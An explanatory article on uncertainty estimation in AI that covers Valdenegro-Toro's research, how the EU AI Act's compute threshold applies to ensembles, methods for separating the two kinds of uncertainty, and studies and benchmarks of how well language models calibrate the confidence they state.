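The other objection in the 2021 paper is harder to answer. Epistemic uncertainty is infeasible to calculate exactly for large networks, so all practical methods approximate it, and the approximations can fail on data that differ from the training set. Valdenegro-Toro cites Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, who found that the quality of uncertainty estimates falls as test images become more corrupted. This is a serious problem for his argument, because unfamiliar data are the main reason he wants the estimates. He answers that researchers should make the quality of uncertainty estimates a goal in itself. That is a sensible research program, but developers can't yet be sure of meeting his rule.

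Two less demanding methods might be enough for many applications. One is to recalibrate a network after training. In the simplest version, a developer divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of labeled examples. With two classes, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.75. This takes very little computation, works on a finished model, and does not change which answer ranks first. It may be enough for a machine that sorts the same products under the same lamps every day.

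Valdenegro-Toro dismisses recalibration in a sentence because it generally doesn't produce high-quality uncertainty. He has a point about unfamiliar inputs. With two classes, recalibrating by changing the temperature never changes the order of inputs by confidence, so a network that was more confident about a strange object than about a familiar one will remain so.

The other route is a separate detector that flags unfamiliar inputs without estimating how likely each answer is to be right. Valdenegro-Toro calls detecting such inputs the most important use of uncertainty, and he acknowledges that some methods do it without producing uncertainty estimates. If detection matters most, his argument supports requiring a good detector, and his insistence on "only" methods with epistemic uncertainty goes too far. An ensemble also improves accuracy and helps users judge answers on familiar inputs,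 but whether those benefits justify several times the computation depends on the application.

### Uncertainty under the EU AI Act

Three years later, he and Radina Stoykova, a legal scholar at Groningen, addressed the argument to lawmakers. In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) proposed requiring uncertainty estimates for deployed AI models. They point to a US lawyer who filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and to an airline that had to honor a refund policy its chatbot had made up.

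They went through the duties that the European Union's AI Act imposes on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, employment and law enforcement, and found a use for uncertainty estimates under each:

| Articles of the Act | Duty | Possible use of uncertainty estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage foreseeable risks | Flag answers that are likely to be wrong |
| 10 | Use good training data | Reveal ambiguous labels and gaps in the data |
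| 11 and 12 | Document the system and keep records | Report calibration and log the confidence of each answer |
| 13 and 14 | Let people understand and oversee the system | Show staff which outputs to check |
| 15 | Be accurate and robust | Detect inputs unlike the training data |

The argument from human oversight is the strongest, since staff can't check every output and need to know where to look. The claim that low confidence would flag possible falsehoods when a model is tricked into writing fake news is less convincing, because a model can be quite sure how to continue an invented story. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova concede that models can still be highly certain of wrong answers and that these methods don't directly address bias. They offer no experiments on general-purpose models, and their graph of computation against uncertainty quality uses synthetic results.

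The Act's wording also leaves developers a lot of discretion. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors. The article does not require developers to estimate the uncertainty of individual answers. It does direct the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures, which is one way uncertainty estimates could be introduced.

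The dilemma in the paper's title comes from a different part of the Act, on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. If one network takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, an ensemble of five takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold, although each network is the same size as before. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova worry that this will discourage developers from adding a safety feature, and ask whether the law should exclude this extra computation.

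### Does the law count it that way?

A developer that releases an ensemble of five networks as one model would probably have to count the computation used to train all five. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't mention ensembles, but as a general rule they tell developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its weights. They also count the training of separate models whose weights a developer merges into one, which is similar, although an ensemble combines predictions rather than weights. Developers may leave out purely diagnostic work and the training of auxiliary models, so one that released a single network and used the other four only to check it might be able to exclude those four. Valdenegro-Toro's point that ensembles improve accuracy would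 weaken the case for exempting the full ensemble. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The dilemma is narrower than the paper suggests. With five networks, it affects only developers whose single network takes between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Below that range the ensemble stays under the threshold, and above it the single network is already over. The choice of method matters too:

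- Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and runs it 10 to 50 times per input with random parts switched off. Most of its extra cost comes in use, which the threshold doesn't cover.
- Some single-network methods add only about 10%, according to Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, which would bring the example to 3.3 × 10²⁴. They note that these methods are less general and sometimes work only for classification.
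- Sub-ensembles fall in between. Suppose the last layers do a tenth of the work, and running the frozen trunk costs a third as much as training it. Each extra set then adds 0.9/3 + 0.1, or 40% of the original computation. Four extra sets bring the total to 7.8 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. But his tests of sub-ensembles were on small image classifiers, not language models.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification. The Commission accepts evidence, such as benchmark results, that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and an ensemble of five modest networks might well meet that test. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, so the developer would have to show that the ensemble is less capable and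 could not argue that its uncertainty estimates make it safer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that adapt someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training computation.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still set the threshold at 10²⁵. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The extra computation can therefore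 already bring new obligations, while the duties that uncertainty estimates would help meet are at least a year away.

### Advice to the public

Valdenegro-Toro also gives ordinary users advice that does not depend on any of this. In a March 2026 IO+ interview about planning holidays with chatbots, he told travelers to be very precise in their instructions, because an AI can't guess what they like. He sees promise in the technology and hopes one day to ask an AI to find the cheapest way to transport something. But he warned, "Always check the output of AI and don't blindly trust it." He does not discuss catastrophic AI risk, a pause in AI development or superintelligence in the interview or in the 2021 and 2024 papers.

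## How well models estimate their own uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro's rule for computer vision requires developers to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Much of his work since 2022 has tested whether existing methods can do this, and whether users can rely on a chatbot's stated confidence.

### Splitting the total in two

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, took a way of splitting uncertainty that others had developed for Monte Carlo dropout and extended it to ensembles and other methods. As in Valdenegro-Toro's course exercise, each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². The total variance then has two parts:

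total = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means. Suppose three networks predict tomorrow's temperature as 10, 12 and 14 degrees, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The aleatoric part is (1 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2. The means average 12, so the epistemic part is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. More than half of the total variance therefore comes from differences between the networks' predictions.

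They tried this on a curve whose noise grows from left to right, training on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and then predicting up to 15. They compared an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect (which switches off random weights) and Flipout (which draws each weight from a learned bell curve). The real noise keeps growing beyond 10, but the ensemble and Flipout predicted a constant amount there. Dropout and DropConnect reported too much epistemic uncertainty inside the training range.

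The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also interfered with each other. A modified training loss, meant to improve the predicted variances, also changed the epistemic uncertainty. Outside the training range, epistemic uncertainty rose for the ensemble but fell for Flipout.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tested the methods on photos of faces that ten people had each labeled for emotion. The ensemble was the most accurate, at 77.8%, compared with 74.8% for an ordinary network and 70.1% for Flipout. Flipout also showed no epistemic uncertainty on the photos they examined. They concluded that ensembles separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty best overall, but the evidence for that ranking is thin because they judged the separation by eye from one curve and the five most ambiguous test photos.

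### A stricter test

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, replaced judgment by eye with a score. Sabatelli and Valdenegro-Toro are the other two authors. They set two requirements:

- Consistency means that each estimate rises with the kind of uncertainty it should measure.
- Orthogonality means that an estimate stays put when only the other kind changes.

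Consistency alone proves little. A single figure for total uncertainty rises with both kinds, so it would pass without separating anything.

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so the group changed one at a time. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. In both experiments, the loss of accuracy indicates how much uncertainty they added. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines four correlations:

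UDE = ¼ × (|r(a, A) − 1| + |r(e, E) − 1| + |r(a, E)| + |r(e, A)|)

Here a and e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, A is the accuracy lost to shuffled labels, E is the accuracy lost to smaller training sets, and r is the correlation. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would score about (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

They compared the 2022 approach, applied to a classifier's raw scores, with one based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a fully certain one has 0. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. If one network gives "robin" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total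 uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is 0.53.

The table gives the average UDE over two image collections, a set of wine measurements and a set of brain signals.

| Method | 2022 approach | Entropy approach |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
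| Ensemble | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The 2022 approach did worse on average than using the total uncertainty for both estimates, with every prediction method. The entropy approach did better, mostly because its epistemic estimates were more consistent. De Jong and colleagues name ensembles as the best choice, although Flipout has the lower average. Flipout may have recovered since 2022 because it was run with a prior, a starting assumption about the weights, in the later experiments but not in the earlier ones.

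On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, an ensemble with the entropy approach had an error score of 0.248. Nearly all of that error arose because the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 (ignoring its sign) with the accuracy lost to smaller training sets, although the photos were no noisier. The epistemic estimate passed both tests. A developer could therefore use the epistemic estimate to decide when to ask a person, but a high aleatoric estimate does not prove that a photo is impossible to classify reliably.

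That result is for networks trained from scratch. When the group adapted networks pretrained on ImageNet to a set of small photos, the UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained only on those photos. Many developers start from pretrained networks, so the 0.545 figure may be more relevant to them.

### Doubts about the division

Independent researchers had already questioned whether the split works. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh published a benchmark in 2024 in which, as de Jong and colleagues report, the two estimates had correlations of at least 0.88 on the small photos and 0.78 on ImageNet. This suggested that both measured much the same thing. De Jong and colleagues reply that noisy photos are often unfamiliar too, so correct estimates would also be correlated. That is fair, but they go too far in calling a high correlation a sign of a well-calibrated model, since two identical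 estimates would also be perfectly correlated.

Wimmer and others raised a more basic problem with the entropy approach in 2023. The two parts have to add up to the total, and each has the same maximum as the total, so when the aleatoric part is at its maximum, the epistemic part must be zero. If all the networks in a bird app answer 50/50 because none of them recognizes the species, the formula classifies all the uncertainty as noise in the data, even though more training photos might remove it.

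The UDE experiments have a related weakness, because they assume that shuffling labels leaves epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged. A model generally learns less from noisier data, so its epistemic uncertainty should rise too. For example, the squared standard error of an average of n measurements is σ²/n, which grows with the noise variance σ². A perfect method might therefore lose some points. The score also describes whole datasets, while a robot or a doctor needs to know how uncertain a prediction is in a single case. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against relying on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in high-stakes settings without testing it thoroughly there.

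### Predicting the effects of radiotherapy

A doctor mainly needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures for deep learning outcome prediction models* (2026), MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, including Valdenegro-Toro, tested how well uncertainty estimates identify those predictions for patients with head and neck cancer. Two of their four models predict dry mouth and trouble swallowing six months after radiotherapy, and the other two predict survival and tumor control after two years.

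Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout worked best. When the team set aside the half of the patients with the most uncertain predictions, the swallowing model's accuracy rose from 0.8 to over 0.9 on the rest. Part of that gain may not require these methods. Only 22% of the patients had trouble swallowing, so predicting "no" for everyone would be 78% accurate, and many of the patients who remained were probably at low risk. One of the three uncertainty measures, binary entropy, depends only on the predicted risk, which a single ordinary network also provides.

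Epistemic uncertainty was harder to isolate. Mutual information, which measures it in the entropy approach, was erratic, and MacRae and colleagues advise against using it for such models. Larger training sets should lower epistemic uncertainty, but the measured values fell only for the ensemble that predicted dry mouth. All the patients came from one hospital, and the survival and tumor models had only 85 test patients. These methods can help a clinic decide which predictions to review, but the evidence doesn't support using them to tell a doctor why a prediction is uncertain.

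### Asking a chatbot how sure it is

Companies that sell commercial chatbots often keep the models' internal probabilities private, but users can still ask a chatbot how confident it is. Researchers call the confidence it states verbalized uncertainty. In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, tested four language models on up to three tasks, with 100 examples per task. The tasks were deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, solving a school math problem, and labeling the names in a sentence. The models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100%.

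| Model | Sentiment: right / confident | Math: right / confident | Names: right / confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% / 78.5% | 93.0% / 99.8% | 95.3% / 97.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0% / 76.9% | 25.0% / 99.8% | 82.7% / 95.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 91.0% / 80.6% | 43.0% / 94.7% | not tested |
| PaLM 2 | 90.0% / 79.4% | 56.0% / 99.6% | not tested |

The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore added a net calibration error, which keeps the sign:

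NCE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)

As before, nᵢ is the number of answers in a confidence group and N is the total. (The paper's formulas divide by the number of groups instead, which would make these results ten times too large, but its reported figures are right.) The sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. For GPT-3.5 on math it is 25.0 − 99.8, or −74.8 points, which is extreme overconfidence. For GPT-4 on sentiment it is 92.0 − 78.5, or +13.5 points, which is underconfidence. In both cases the ECE is the same as the NCE without the plus or minus sign, because none of the gaps cancel out.

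Groot and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that the models are mostly overconfident, but on sentiment three of the four were clearly underconfident. The math results are more damaging, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stated the same average confidence although GPT-4 got 93 problems right and GPT-3.5 got 25. The researchers ask whether GPT-4 was better calibrated or just more accurate. They also told the models not to show intermediate steps, which probably lowered accuracy on math.

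They also tested two models that accept images, using 39 photographs from Japan chosen to be difficult. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with 62.6% confidence, and Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time with 88.4% confidence. With so few photos, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 16 points, so chance could explain GPT-4V's 11-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but not Gemini's 38-point gap. Shown a flock of more than 100 birds, GPT-4V declined to count them and gave 0% confidence. But when shown a photo of five octopuses, it reported one with 100% confidence.

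### Noisy and blurred photos

A well-calibrated model should become less confident as a picture gets worse. For *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro added noise, blur or compression to photos at five levels of severity and checked more than 3,700 answers from GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus by hand. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but confidence fell much less, so the calibration error grew. The effect was clearest on the difficult photos from Japan. In one easy example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With a little noise added, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

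For counting questions, the models had to give a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the right number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The best guess was often fairly close, but the range around it was too narrow.

GPT-4V was the best calibrated model, and it also refused to answer the difficult questions more often than the others. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so some of GPT-4V's advantage may come from skipping the worst photos, although a refusal is usually better for the user than a wrong answer given with confidence.

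### Independent tests in 2026

Newer models are still overconfident on average, but by less than the 2023 results might suggest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less than their accuracy did. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, they claimed a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. When guessing to within 20 years, they claimed 81%, but the true chance was 92%. This pattern could explain the underconfidence on sentiment in the Groningen study, but not GPT-4's slight overconfidence on math, because GPT-4 was as accurate on math as on sentiment.

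Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the lifespan questions. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with an honest 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five of the fifteen models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is no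 longer a safe assumption about the strongest models.

Small models remain poor at stating their confidence, and the answer format makes a big difference. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles that lacked the information needed for a definite answer. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it could express doubt in words such as "might", in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. Tests that allow only a numerical answer may therefore miss doubts that a model would express in a sentence.

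A model's internal signals can also be more informative than the confidence it states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) followed up the Groningen work on damaged photos with two small models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. For one of them, Qwen2-VL, stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% whatever the damage. Under severe glare, it got 13 of 100 photos wrong, and the probability it assigned to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. The difference looks even larger on undamaged photos, but the model made only one mistake there. In very dark photos, accuracy fell to 22% and neither signal was much use.

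*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence depends on a largely separate internal signal. If so, finding better ways to read that information from inside the model might help more than changing how the model is asked for its confidence.

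### Guessing and calibration in late 2026

Valdenegro-Toro's complaint that AI almost always gives an answer, even when it doesn't know, now fits some leading models much better than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm changed the question set in October, so earlier rates are not directly comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

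A more accurate model does not necessarily guess less. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an overall score of only 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Right answers raise the overall score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals don't affect it. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined 10%, so it guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it could not answer correctly.

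These rates don't measure calibration, because the test doesn't use the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with 100% confidence, then guesses on the other 40 with 10% confidence and gets four right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%. Another model answers 62 of the questions, gets 60 right and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 5%, but if it states 70% confidence in every answer, it is underconfident by about 27 points.

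A model can have low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. For example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and always says "80%" would be perfectly calibrated, but a traveler checking its hotel bookings couldn't tell which ones it had made up.
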